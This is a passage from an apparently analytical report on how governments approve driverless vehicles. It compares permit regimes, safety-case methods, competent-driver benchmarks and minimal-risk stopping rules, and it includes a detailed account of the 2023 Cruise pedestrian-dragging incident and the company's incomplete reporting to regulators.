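States make most decisions about driverless operation. California requires a series of permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for deployment. To get a deployment permit, a company has to describe the ODD, supply evidence from its testing and certify that the vehicle can obey traffic laws, and the department must be satisfied that the vehicle is safe for public roads. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. Either agency can refuse, and the department can suspend a permit at short notice. It suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

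Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2017 that let companies run driverless vehicles without a state permit, as long as the vehicles were insured and registered, carried a data recorder and could obey traffic laws. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature introduced a state authorisation for commercial driverless services, which became compulsory in 2026. To get it, a company states that its vehicles meet the legal requirements, including the ability to reach a minimal risk condition, and supplies a plan for first responders. The state does not assess the driving itself, but it can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

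California and Texas have moved closer together, since both now keep a list of companies that may operate automated vehicles and can remove a company from it. But a California official must still judge the evidence before a company offers its first ride, whereas in Texas a company can begin on its own assurances.

### China and Australia

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. In December 2025 it approved the first two Level 3 models, for use on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. City governments separately license robotaxi services. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the ministry's national rule on ADS safety followed the UN's draft GTR but added further, more detailed provisions to fit the national system. China may therefore end up with more fixed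 requirements than the UN drafters wanted, and a manufacturer with a Regulation 185 approval will still have to apply separately in China.

Australia has been working on its law the longest, but the framework was still a proposal when the UN working group discussed it in Sydney in October 2026. Under the policy that the National Transport Commission published in 2022, the federal government would assess the ADS and the company behind it before first supply. A new national regulator would then enforce a continuing duty of safety on that company, which the 2018 plan for a safety assurance system lacked, and could suspend the ADS. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no UN type approvals itself, so it will depend heavily on how well other countries' authorities carry out those approvals.

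### Prior approval and self-certification compared

| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence | Power to refuse before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, from about January 2027 | Approval authority of one country that applies it | SMS audit, safety case, tests | Yes, but only for the authority that receives the application |
| UN GTR 26 | Nobody, until a country adopts it | The same | Depends on national law |
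| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority of one member state | Safety concept, scenarios, tests, SMS | Yes. Member states also control operation |
| Great Britain, full scheme planned for 2027 | Secretary of State | Ability to drive safely and legally, fitness of the company | Yes |
| Great Britain, passenger permits | National government, with local consent for taxi-like services | Permit application | Yes |
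| US federal law | Manufacturer | Its own certification, with no standard for driving | No, except where the vehicle needs an exemption |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission | Test evidence and certifications | Yes |
| Texas | Department of Motor Vehicles | The company's statements | Only if the company does not meet the formal conditions |
| China | Industry ministry, with cities for robotaxi services | Technical assessment of the model | Yes |
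| Australia, planned | Federal government, then a national regulator | Assessment of the ADS and the company | Yes |

One argument for prior approval is that a company that has spent years and a great deal of money on an ADS is a poor judge of whether to wait another six months. The people most exposed, such as pedestrians and ambulance crews, have no contract with the company and no say in its decision. An outside assessor can raise difficult questions while problems are still easy to fix. Self-certification relies on correcting problems afterwards, usually once something has gone wrong. A flaw that matters only in rare emergencies may take years to appear, while the company keeps adding vehicles that share it. Common rules also spare developers the "fragmented approaches" that Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher, complains of in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for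 automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), although governments could agree on common rules for self-certification too.

Defenders of self-certification can reply that the assessor knows much less than the company and sees mainly what the company chooses to present. Approving a weak safety case may do harm, because the public and the courts will treat the approval as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Approval is also slow, as NHTSA's trouble with exemptions shows, while developers may change the software every few weeks. If automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, each month of delay leads to more deaths. An objective standard also protects a company from officials who are merely nervous or want to favour a domestic rival.

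The argument from delay is weaker than it looks, because it assumes what the company has yet to show. The point about the assessor's ignorance is more serious. No authority can learn from documents how a vehicle will behave in an event that neither side has thought of, so prior approval and self-certification are about equally poor at dealing with such events. Prior approval works better for emergencies that someone can name in advance, such as the ambulance at the red light, because an assessor can demand to see what the car does and reject it if it responds badly.

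For flaws that nobody foresaw, the size of the first release matters more than who certifies the vehicle. Suppose such a flaw causes one death per 100 million kilometres on average, and each robotaxi drives 100,000 kilometres a year. A fleet of 100 would cause an average of one death every ten years, and a fleet of 10,000 would cause ten a year. Permits that start with a small fleet and allow more vehicles as the safety record builds, such as California's or NHTSA's new authorisations, limit this harm. A type approval with no cap on the number of vehicles doesn't limit it unless the country where they run sets its own cap.

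## The safety case and the competent and careful driver

An authority judges an application under Regulation 185 by two standards. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the January draft required an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver. Neither standard contains a number, so the authority's decision depends heavily on how the manufacturer interprets the wording and whether the authority accepts that interpretation.

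### What the two standards mean

ISO 26262, an engineering standard on faults in vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This leaves society to decide how much risk is acceptable and gives engineers little guidance. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a more definite benchmark, the "overall level of risk" of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully.

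The word "overall" would let a manufacturer offset one danger against another. For example, a car's poor record of avoiding pedestrians could be offset by its almost never hitting a lorry. Regulation 157 limits this with requirements for individual events. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

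The draft of GTR 26 went further, requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (quoted by Sidley). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main lobby group for carmakers in the United States, supported adopting the GTR but told NHTSA that no driving system could meet this requirement. Sensors can't see through a parked van, other people behave unpredictably, and a car needs some distance to stop. The Alliance wanted the rule to prohibit unreasonable risk instead. Its objection is a good one under self-certification, since a manufacturer can't certify that its cars will never cause a collision. The wording is less of a problem for an approval authority, which can decide that a car that had no time to stop did not cause the crash.

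The Alliance made the same complaint about "competent and careful". The draft did not define the human baseline or specify how a company would show that its ADS is equivalent to it. In Britain, a driver commits careless driving by falling below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court applies that test to a single occasion after the event, but an approval authority has to apply it to a whole fleet in advance.

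Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets two aims for the safety principles that will guide authorisation. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better with these vehicles on the road than without them. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* (2026), a consultation document published in June, deals separately with identifying careful and competent behaviours and with the overall improvement in road safety.

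### The average driver and the total number of injuries

Other benchmarks were available. An industry paper published by the BMW Group sets the goal of a "positive risk balance" compared with average human driving. Before the British Act, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

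An ADS can be safer per kilometre than the average human driver and still fail the competent and careful standard, or even increase the total number of injuries. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 100 people per billion kilometres on average, and that the careful and sober ones injure 60. An ADS that injures 80 would beat the average but not meet the standard. If it then replaced all human driving, and cheap robotaxis increased the distance driven by 30%, injuries would rise from 100 to 104 for every billion kilometres that people used to drive.

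Total injuries can also fall while some people become less safe, for example if passenger deaths fall by more than cyclist deaths rise. Replies to the Law Commissions raised the fairness of how risk is distributed too.

The competent and careful standard also differs from the others in how it applies to a single mistake. A fleet with an excellent injury record might still occasionally drive into the back of a stationary fire engine. A careful driver would not do that, and the fleet's good record elsewhere doesn't make the driving competent. This matters for emergencies because they are such a small share of driving that a fleet could handle them badly with hardly any effect on its average.

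### Reference drivers and behaviours

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal of 31 May that named two approaches for the UN guidance on how a manufacturer should apply the standard.

The first approach uses a reference driver. Engineers build a mathematical model of how an attentive human perceives and reacts, put the model and the ADS in the same traffic conflict, and compare the results. The comparison gives a number that other people can check. But the model covers only what the engineers include, usually the last few seconds before a collision.

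The behaviour-based approach starts with a description of what competent and careful drivers do, such as slowing beside parked cars or leaving room for a cyclist. Testers then check whether the ADS does the same. This approach covers the minutes before a conflict and the conflict itself, and it suits situations without a collision, such as making way for an ambulance. However, someone has to write the description, and a manufacturer that writes its own may describe what its vehicle already does.

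The choice of approach affects which vehicles pass. A cautious vehicle with mediocre reactions might do well under the behaviour-based approach and badly against a reference driver, while one that reacts fast but approaches hazards too quickly might do the reverse. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later revision of the guidance did not presume that either approach was better. It treated the competent and careful driver as a "general concept" and allowed manufacturers to combine approaches, provided they explained their choice and took account of national differences. Companies that use data on real drivers must also select and interpret it appropriately.

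This compromise lets each manufacturer choose the approach that makes its vehicle look best. An authority could reasonably ask for both, because a reference driver is the better standard for the last two seconds of a sudden conflict, and a description of behaviour is better for the driving before it.

### The driver model in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulation No. 157 contains the clearest official example of a reference driver. Its guidance covers three sudden conflicts on a motorway: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes hard. If the reference driver could have avoided the collision, it counts as preventable and the system must avoid it too.

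The regulation offers two models. In the first, the driver can only brake. Timing starts when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because drivers normally wander by up to that much. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose that an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h in slow motorway traffic, and that a car doing 20 km/h moves into its lane without changing speed. The gap closes at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. The model driver needs the following distance to match the other car's speed without hitting it:

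- 12.8 metres during the 1.15 seconds of evaluation and reaction
- 6.2 metres while the braking builds up
- 5.1 metres at full braking

That makes about 24 metres, measured from the moment the other car leaves its normal zone.

Regulation 157 also has a binding rule for cut-ins, which starts measuring later, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that point exceeds

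v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. This corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². In the example it comes to 1.28 seconds, or a gap of 14.2 metres. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measuring point. If exactly that much time separates the two starting points, the gap shrinks by 8 metres between them, and the model driver needs about 16 metres at the later point. With a gap of 15 metres, the model driver would therefore hit the other car at a speed difference of roughly 15 km/h, but the automated system has to avoid it. The rule is stricter than the human model here, which fits the expectation stated in the regulation that a system may prevent some collisions that a human could not.

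The calculation assumes a dry road, and with half the grip the model driver would need about 32 metres instead of 24. It also assumes that the other car doesn't brake after cutting in, that nobody is following too closely behind, and that the driver can't steer away. Most importantly, it assumes that the driver does nothing until the other car leaves its normal zone. A careful driver might have noticed the other car closing on a slow lorry and eased off earlier.

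The second model deals with part of this because its driver anticipates, braking gently at up to 4 m/s² when a cut-in begins to look risky and at up to 6 m/s² when it becomes critical. The software for this model is public, so outsiders can check its results. But a manufacturer may take guidance from either model, so the competent and careful driver has two official definitions even for three simple motorway conflicts, and the two can give different results on whether a particular collision was preventable.

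City streets are harder still. Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid hitting a pedestrian when travelling at up to 60 km/h, but only if the pedestrian is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. A child who runs out from between parked cars meets neither condition. This gap matters little on the motorways the regulation was written for, where pedestrians are prohibited, but a robotaxi company has to build its own model for such a child.

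### Waymo's test against a reference driver

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published such a comparison in 2022. Its model driver, NIEON, is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In simulation, they replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with NIEON and then with Waymo's ADS. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. The ADS avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

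NIEON is a demanding benchmark, since real drivers are sometimes distracted or drunk. But the difference in crashes avoided was only one crash in eight, the set of crashes was small and came from one suburb, and Waymo built both the model and the simulation. The test also started from mistakes that humans had made, so it could not reveal a mistake that only an ADS would make, such as stopping across the exit of a fire station.

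On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the robotaxi had braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

If those figures are right, the ADS reacted better than a very good human would have. But the model driver starts at the speed the robotaxi had chosen, so the comparison doesn't test whether a careful driver would have been going slower. It was school drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. A careful driver who had already slowed to 10 mph could not have hit the child at 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation that included whether the robotaxi had been cautious enough for the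 setting.

### A safety case for one ambulance

An ambulance approaching from behind is a different kind of problem, because the automated vehicle can fail without hitting anyone. The manufacturer must use several kinds of evidence to argue that its vehicle will respond well. The steps below are for a robotaxi in a British city.

The case begins with a top claim that someone could show to be false. For example, the manufacturer might claim that, within its ODD, the robotaxi gives way to an ambulance approaching from behind on an emergency call at least as promptly and safely as a competent and careful driver would. "The vehicle is safe around ambulances" would be too vague. The manufacturer must also define "giving way", which in Britain, for example, might mean clearing the ambulance's path without passing a red light.

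Next, the manufacturer identifies the sub-claims that must be true for the top claim to hold. This set of sub-claims must also be complete. A robotaxi that detects every siren and pulls over correctly still fails if it then moves off into the path of a second ambulance.

Each sub-claim then needs evidence, and the evidence relies on assumptions. The last step is to look for "defeaters", meaning facts that would break the argument even if all the evidence were correct.

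| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi detects the ambulance early enough | Track tests with local sirens and lights, recordings from city traffic | Ambulances on a call use their sirens | Crews drive with lights only at night, and the detector relies on sound |
| It recognises that the ambulance needs its lane | Recorded encounters, including ambulances on side streets and across the median | Direction is clear from sound and cameras | Echoes between tall buildings make the siren seem to come from ahead |
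| It chooses a manoeuvre that clears the path and endangers nobody | Simulated and track scenarios with cyclists, queues and red lights | There is usually room at the side | In rush hour, the only free space is beyond the stop line |
| It waits until every emergency vehicle has passed | Track tests with two or more vehicles | Vehicles in a convoy follow closely | The second ambulance is 15 seconds behind |
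| A fault does not make it block the road | Fault analysis, tests with a disconnected microphone | The vehicle notices the fault | Dirt muffles the microphone without triggering a warning |
| All this remains true in service | Checks before each software release, reports from ambulance crews | Crews know how to report a problem | A new siren comes into use and nobody tells the company |

An example makes the first row more precise. Suppose the robotaxi needs ten seconds to confirm what it has detected, find a space and move over. If it is driving at 50 km/h and the ambulance at 80, the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second, so it must detect the ambulance at least 83 metres away. If it is driving at 10 km/h, the gap closes at 19.4 metres per second and the required distance rises to 194 metres. Tests at normal city speed would therefore not support the claim for slow traffic, where an ambulance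 most needs other vehicles to move.

If an assessor finds that ambulance crews often switch off their sirens at night, the manufacturer can honestly respond by adding evidence that the cameras detect blue lights without a siren, changing the vehicle, or restricting the claim to daytime and stopping operation at night. Only rewording the claim to fit the old evidence would not help patients.

The defeater in the third row is the conflict between the ambulance and the red light again. It is harder to address because better sensors won't remove it, and the manufacturer has to state in the safety case what the robotaxi will do and why.

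HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a study for the UK transport department, recommended that developers submit a safety case report to the regulator instead of following one fixed assurance method. Developers could then use different techniques, and the regulator would still have a record to examine. For the ambulance, the manufacturer would have to explain in that report why these six sub-claims are enough, which is harder than supporting any one of them.

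### Where the engineering standards fit

Four engineering standards help with different parts of this argument.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, so it applies mainly to the fifth row. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the people involved could still control it. A higher rating calls for stricter design and testing. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, which raises the ratings. Engineers can easily overlook the patient in this analysis, because they usually have collisions in mind when they rate hazards.

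ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs when nothing is broken. It applies when the microphones work perfectly but an echo misleads the software, so it serves the first four rows. Developers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such errors and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't know about. Regulation No. 157 makes the same division between "functional safety", which concerns faults, and "operational safety", which concerns misperception, bad weather and foreseeable misuse.

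ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the ADS as a whole. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* describes it as guidance for achieving and demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems, from design and testing through to after deployment. It would help a manufacturer connect all six rows. But it exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it came out, probably including most of today's robotaxis.

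UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is about the safety case. It lists the topics a safety case should cover, including mistakes that developers often overlook, and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a minimum level of driving performance. An assessor using UL 4600 would ask whether the manufacturer had considered a second ambulance, but the standard does not specify how quickly the robotaxi has to pull over.

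A manufacturer can follow one of these standards closely and still leave gaps in areas it does not cover. MISRA, a British-based group that publishes guidelines for vehicle software, limited its 2019 guidelines on safety arguments to the safety case that ISO 26262 requires. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) treats personal transport as a service and covers manufacturing, maintenance and decommissioning as well as development. Maintenance matters because a mechanic who refits a microphone the wrong way round can undermine the safety case for ambulances, just as a programming error can.

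### What an audit of the safety management system adds

A safety case describes the vehicle and what the company knew at one point in time. The company uses its safety management system to detect later changes and respond to them. For example, if the ambulance service buys new sirens, someone at the company has to hear of it, be competent to see that it matters, and have the authority to suspend the company's vehicle service if necessary. An audit, unlike a track test, can show whether the company has such a person.

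According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft UN guidance would have the authority check that the company's safety policy covers its objectives, its organisation, evidence of its commitment to safety and how it involves staff in a safety culture. The authority would also look at the qualifications of people who make safety decisions, training plans and communication channels. Sidley adds that the safety management system requires periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

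Some proposed edits weakened the guidance. One replaced "effective communication channels" with "existence of communication channels". Another removed the expectation that companies develop competence through structured training, leaving only a check that training plans exist and are maintained. Existence is easier to audit than effectiveness, but a company could meet the weaker wording on communication with an email address that nobody reads. For the ambulance case, an auditor would do better to trace one paramedic's complaint through the company to see who read it and what changed.

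The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to regulating company processes at all. It argues that such processes set no minimum level of vehicle safety and depend on the judgement of the people involved, and that outside review does not make them less subjective. I think the Alliance is right that a good process can produce an unsafe vehicle.

But without such processes, a company is unlikely to notice when a good vehicle becomes a bad one, so the audit is a useful supplement to evidence about the driving, though it can't replace it.

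The Netherlands has proposed extending the idea to AI. GlobalAutoRegs lists the Dutch presentation of October 2026 on an "AI management system", which would cover training data, model development, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to approve each updated model again. For an ADS that learns to recognise sirens from data, the audit would then matter even more, because a new model could lose an ability the old one had.

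### Confirmation bias and untested assumptions

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and recommended that analysts instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed shortly before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. A robotaxi company whose vehicles have driven millions of kilometres without incident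 could easily make the same mistake and assume that they respond safely to ambulances.

Supporters of safety cases reply that a good case is open to challenge. The search for defeaters requires someone to try to refute the argument, and UL 4600 adds an independent assessor. Under Regulation No. 157, the approval authority must also use targeted spot checks and tests to verify that the argument is strong enough and that the manufacturer follows the processes it describes. For the ambulance scenario, the authority could borrow an ambulance, choose a street and time that the company doesn't know in advance, and observe how the automated vehicle responds.

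The spot check is the most convincing of these replies because it produces evidence that the company did not select. Independent assessment alone is weaker protection. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and the review criticised that adviser for failing to do its job properly. An assessor who is paid by the manufacturer and reads only what the manufacturer supplies may overlook the same problems the manufacturer does.

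The other main criticism is that a safety case can be logical and still fail because it rests on an unchecked assumption, such as that ambulance crews use their sirens at night. The usual reply is to write down each assumption and attach a measurement to it, such as the share of ambulance encounters in which the robotaxi detected lights but no siren. If the share is higher than the case assumed, the company has to revise the case. This method misses any assumption that nobody recognised as one, and a long, tidy document can make readers less likely to look for it.

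These criticisms are reasons to distrust a safety case presented without independent tests, but they are weaker reasons to abandon safety cases. A fixed test also rests on assumptions, such as that a second ambulance wouldn't matter when the test includes only one, and its designers seldom have to write them down.

### Situations without a settled human practice

The competent and careful standard works best where drivers broadly agree on what to do. For example, German law requires drivers in a motorway traffic jam to form a corridor for emergency vehicles between the leftmost lane and the lane next to it, and drivers learn to do this. Regulation No. 157 lets an automated car leave its lane to form such a corridor where national rules or the "common practise" of other road users call for it.

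There is much less agreement about what a driver should do at a British red light with an ambulance behind. Some drivers wait, some edge over the line, and some drive through. Data on what most of them do would not show what a careful driver should do, since many are panicking. Under the Highway Code, drivers should obey the signal, but a paramedic may consider a driver who creeps forward two metres more competent than one who waits.

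The competent and careful driver standard is even harder to apply to wildfires, because most people have never driven away from one. Some situations have no human driver to compare against, such as when a firefighter wants to move an empty robotaxi off a hose.

A manufacturer could instead use the other standard and argue that its chosen response avoids unreasonable risk. It would compare the likely harm from each option, including harm to the patient or to people whom the fire crew can't reach. This is better than pretending that a human practice exists, but the probabilities will often be guesses, and the manufacturer has an interest in guesses that support its choice.

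Regulators could also decide the response themselves, after consulting the emergency services and publishing their reasons. For example, they could give cars a narrow permission to creep over the stop line. Every manufacturer would then have to demonstrate the same behaviour, and ambulance crews would know what to expect from a car with nobody in it. Regulators would have to be willing to change the rule when crews report problems.

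Until a regulator does this, the safety case should record the response as the manufacturer's own decision, because describing it as simply what a competent and careful driver would do hides the fact that someone chose it.

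## Stopping as the response to trouble

No manufacturer can write a separate response for every kind of trouble, so most safety cases rely on a general one, in which the ADS stops the vehicle if it can no longer drive safely. Most regimes require this. Stopping is often right, but that depends on where the vehicle stops, what lies around or under it, and how many other vehicles stop at the same time.

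### From the fault to the stopped vehicle

The sequence starts when the ADS detects a problem. Under the EU regulation, it must diagnose its own faults, judge whether it can still perform the whole driving task, and anticipate the limits of its ODD. Some faults don't require a stop. For example, a robotaxi that loses one of several overlapping cameras might slow down and finish the trip. But if a failure prevents the ADS from driving, or the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD, the European Commission requires a "minimal risk manoeuvre", the last stretch of driving before the vehicle stops. The ADS must warn the passengers and other road users, for example with the hazard lights, and alert the remote operator if there is one.

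A vehicle in trouble can only bring itself to a stop with the equipment that still works. Designers of driverless vehicles therefore usually fit backup brakes, a second power supply and a second computer that can at least bring the car to a halt. If the brakes or steering have failed, the EU regulation requires only that the stopping manoeuvre take account of the braking and steering performance that remains.

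In a motorway car, the first response is to hand control to the fallback user. An older text of UN Regulation No. 157, reproduced by MarkLines, already required the system to be able to stop if the driver did not respond appropriately. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time and another 160 while braking at 4 m/s², so it stops more than half a kilometre after the takeover request. In a severe failure, the system may begin the stop at once.

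The new UN rules were less clear about cases where there is too little time for a handover. In September 2026, four countries and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an explicit requirement, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that the ADS go straight to a mitigated risk condition (MRC) in such cases. Without this requirement, a person who has been reading might be given control two seconds before a crash.

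### What the rules require of the stopping place

The UN rules are less strict than the EU standard of "the safest possible place". According to guidance proposed in 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they specify when a vehicle must reach an MRC but not how it gets there or what the end state is. Under this guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot. A car stopped in the fast lane can therefore have reached an MRC, as can one in a parking space. A separate paragraph of the UN regulation covers unreasonable disruption of traffic, and an authority could use it against a manufacturer whose vehicles habitually stop in traffic. Drafters were still revising the guidance on that paragraph in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

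Definitions of the end state also differ. The EU definition mentions only the risk of a crash. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, refers to "a collision or other loss", which would include a passenger overcome by smoke. Nevada's regulation (2023) defines the condition as a "reasonably safe state" that may but need not include a complete stop. That wording could allow a damaged vehicle to move slowly out of danger, but it also gives an assessor less to check.

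A more basic ambiguity is whether the MRC accounts for the ADS's own limitations. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates the "attainable" MRC, which the vehicle can reach given everything that is wrong with it, from the "expected" MRC, which ignores constraints in the ADS. Suppose a robotaxi beside a wide, empty shoulder loses its forward cameras, and its ADS can no longer see well enough to change lanes. The attainable MRC is a stop in the lane, while the expected MRC is a stop on the shoulder, because the road, engine and steering would all have allowed it. SAE's definition of the levels of automation corresponds to the attainable MRC, but people often use the term to mean the expected MRC, as SAE's own document sometimes does.

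If an authority judges manufacturers by the attainable MRC, a company that saves money on backup cameras is held to a lower standard, because its vehicles can do less after a failure. The authority would do better to start from the expected MRC and make the manufacturer justify every case in which the vehicle falls short of it.

Engineers have started to sort stops by quality. According to its summary, an international standard on these manoeuvres (ISO, 2024) distinguishes a stop in the traffic lane from one on the shoulder and gives principles for choosing between them, but does not cover how the ADS detects that it needs to stop. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 paper, argues for hierarchies of MRCs for different degrees of degradation. A robotaxi with a weak battery could still drive to its depot, one with a dirty sensor could reach a side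 street, and one with no working perception could only brake. The vocabulary was also unsettled enough that an industry group published a taxonomy of stops, SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025).

### What must happen afterwards

An EU-approved vehicle may leave the stopped state only once the ADS's self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. If a robotaxi stopped for fog, its ADS can confirm without an operator that the fog has lifted. If the ADS cannot drive, a person within ten metres may move the vehicle with a hand-held control at no more than 6 km/h. That person has to reach the vehicle first, which may take a long time if the traffic it has held up is blocking the road.

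In March 2026, the European Commission added two sensible details for cars that park themselves. A momentary positioning error that makes a car seem to be outside its operational design domain does not justify a minimal risk condition (MRC), and a human driver may take a stopped car out of the MRC.

The EU rule on collisions is more troubling. After a crash, the ADS must aim to stop the vehicle and then to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the vehicle has stopped in a live lane, "the safest possible place" may be the kerb, so on one reading the ADS should drive there. The rule requires checks of the vehicle's safe operational state before normal operation resumes, but it does not require the ADS to confirm that nobody is under the vehicle before starting the manoeuvre.

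### Four places where a stopped vehicle is not safe

The premise behind these rules is that a stopped vehicle is safe, or at least safer than one that keeps going. This makes physical sense because a stationary car cannot run into anyone and adds no energy of its own to a collision, but everything around it keeps moving.

The danger of stopping on a motorway is being hit from behind. Suppose a driver following a lorry at 100 km/h sees a stopped car only when the lorry swerves, leaving 70 metres to brake. The driver covers about 42 metres in a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Even after braking hard, at 7 m/s², over the remaining 28 metres, the driver hits the stopped car at about 70 km/h. The stopped car's hazard lights don't help, because the lorry hides them until it swerves. Its passengers may be no safer getting out.

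At a level crossing, a train cannot swerve and can hardly slow down in time. At 120 km/h, braking at 0.7 m/s², it needs about 800 metres to stop. A careful driver does not enter a crossing until there is room on the far side, and an ADS can follow the same rule. If a fault appears when the car is already on the rails, a gentle stop is about the worst response, and rolling another ten metres with a possibly faulty sensor is much safer.

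In a tunnel fire, stopping can be dangerous even if no other vehicle is moving. In the Mont Blanc tunnel in 1999, a lorry caught fire and 39 people died, most of them in vehicles that had stopped behind it. As in a wildfire, an ADS that stops because of smoke would leave its passengers in the smoke. They would then need to know to get out and walk, and the car would have to let them out.

On a narrow street that an ambulance needs, the patient bears the risk, and crash statistics will not record it.

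In most of these cases, the vehicle would do much less harm if it moved a little further before stopping, or moved again afterwards. This is why designers program vehicles to pull over, but pulling over also caused the best-known injury from an automated vehicle's fallback.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Shortly before 9.30 that evening, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Chevrolet Bolt belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise's board and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

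Exponent found that the Cruise vehicle had barely begun to slow when it hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her. It stopped briefly, then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) towards the side of the road with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It made its final stop only when it detected a problem with a wheel. She survived with severe injuries.

The ADS had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over out of traffic. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her feet and lower legs were visible in one of its side cameras from the impact until the final stop. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

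Nothing had broken, and the car moved to clear the lane, as its designers intended it to do after a minor side impact. The fault lay in letting an uncertain classification determine whether it moved. Moving after hitting a person may kill her, which is far worse than blocking a lane for some minutes after a side impact. The car should therefore move only if it has good evidence that nobody is near the wheels, and the missing pedestrian was evidence that somebody was.

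Cruise met regulators and city officials the next day. By then, Quinn Emanuel found, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise's representatives played a video without pointing out the second movement, which they expected officials to notice for themselves, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators.

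After the state suspended its permits, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the vehicles would stay where they were after more kinds of collision. Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. It then admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

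For an approval authority, the reporting failure matters as much as the software. An outsider could have learned from the crash itself that a vehicle had hit someone, but would have needed the company's data to learn that the vehicle's safety response had made the injuries worse.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

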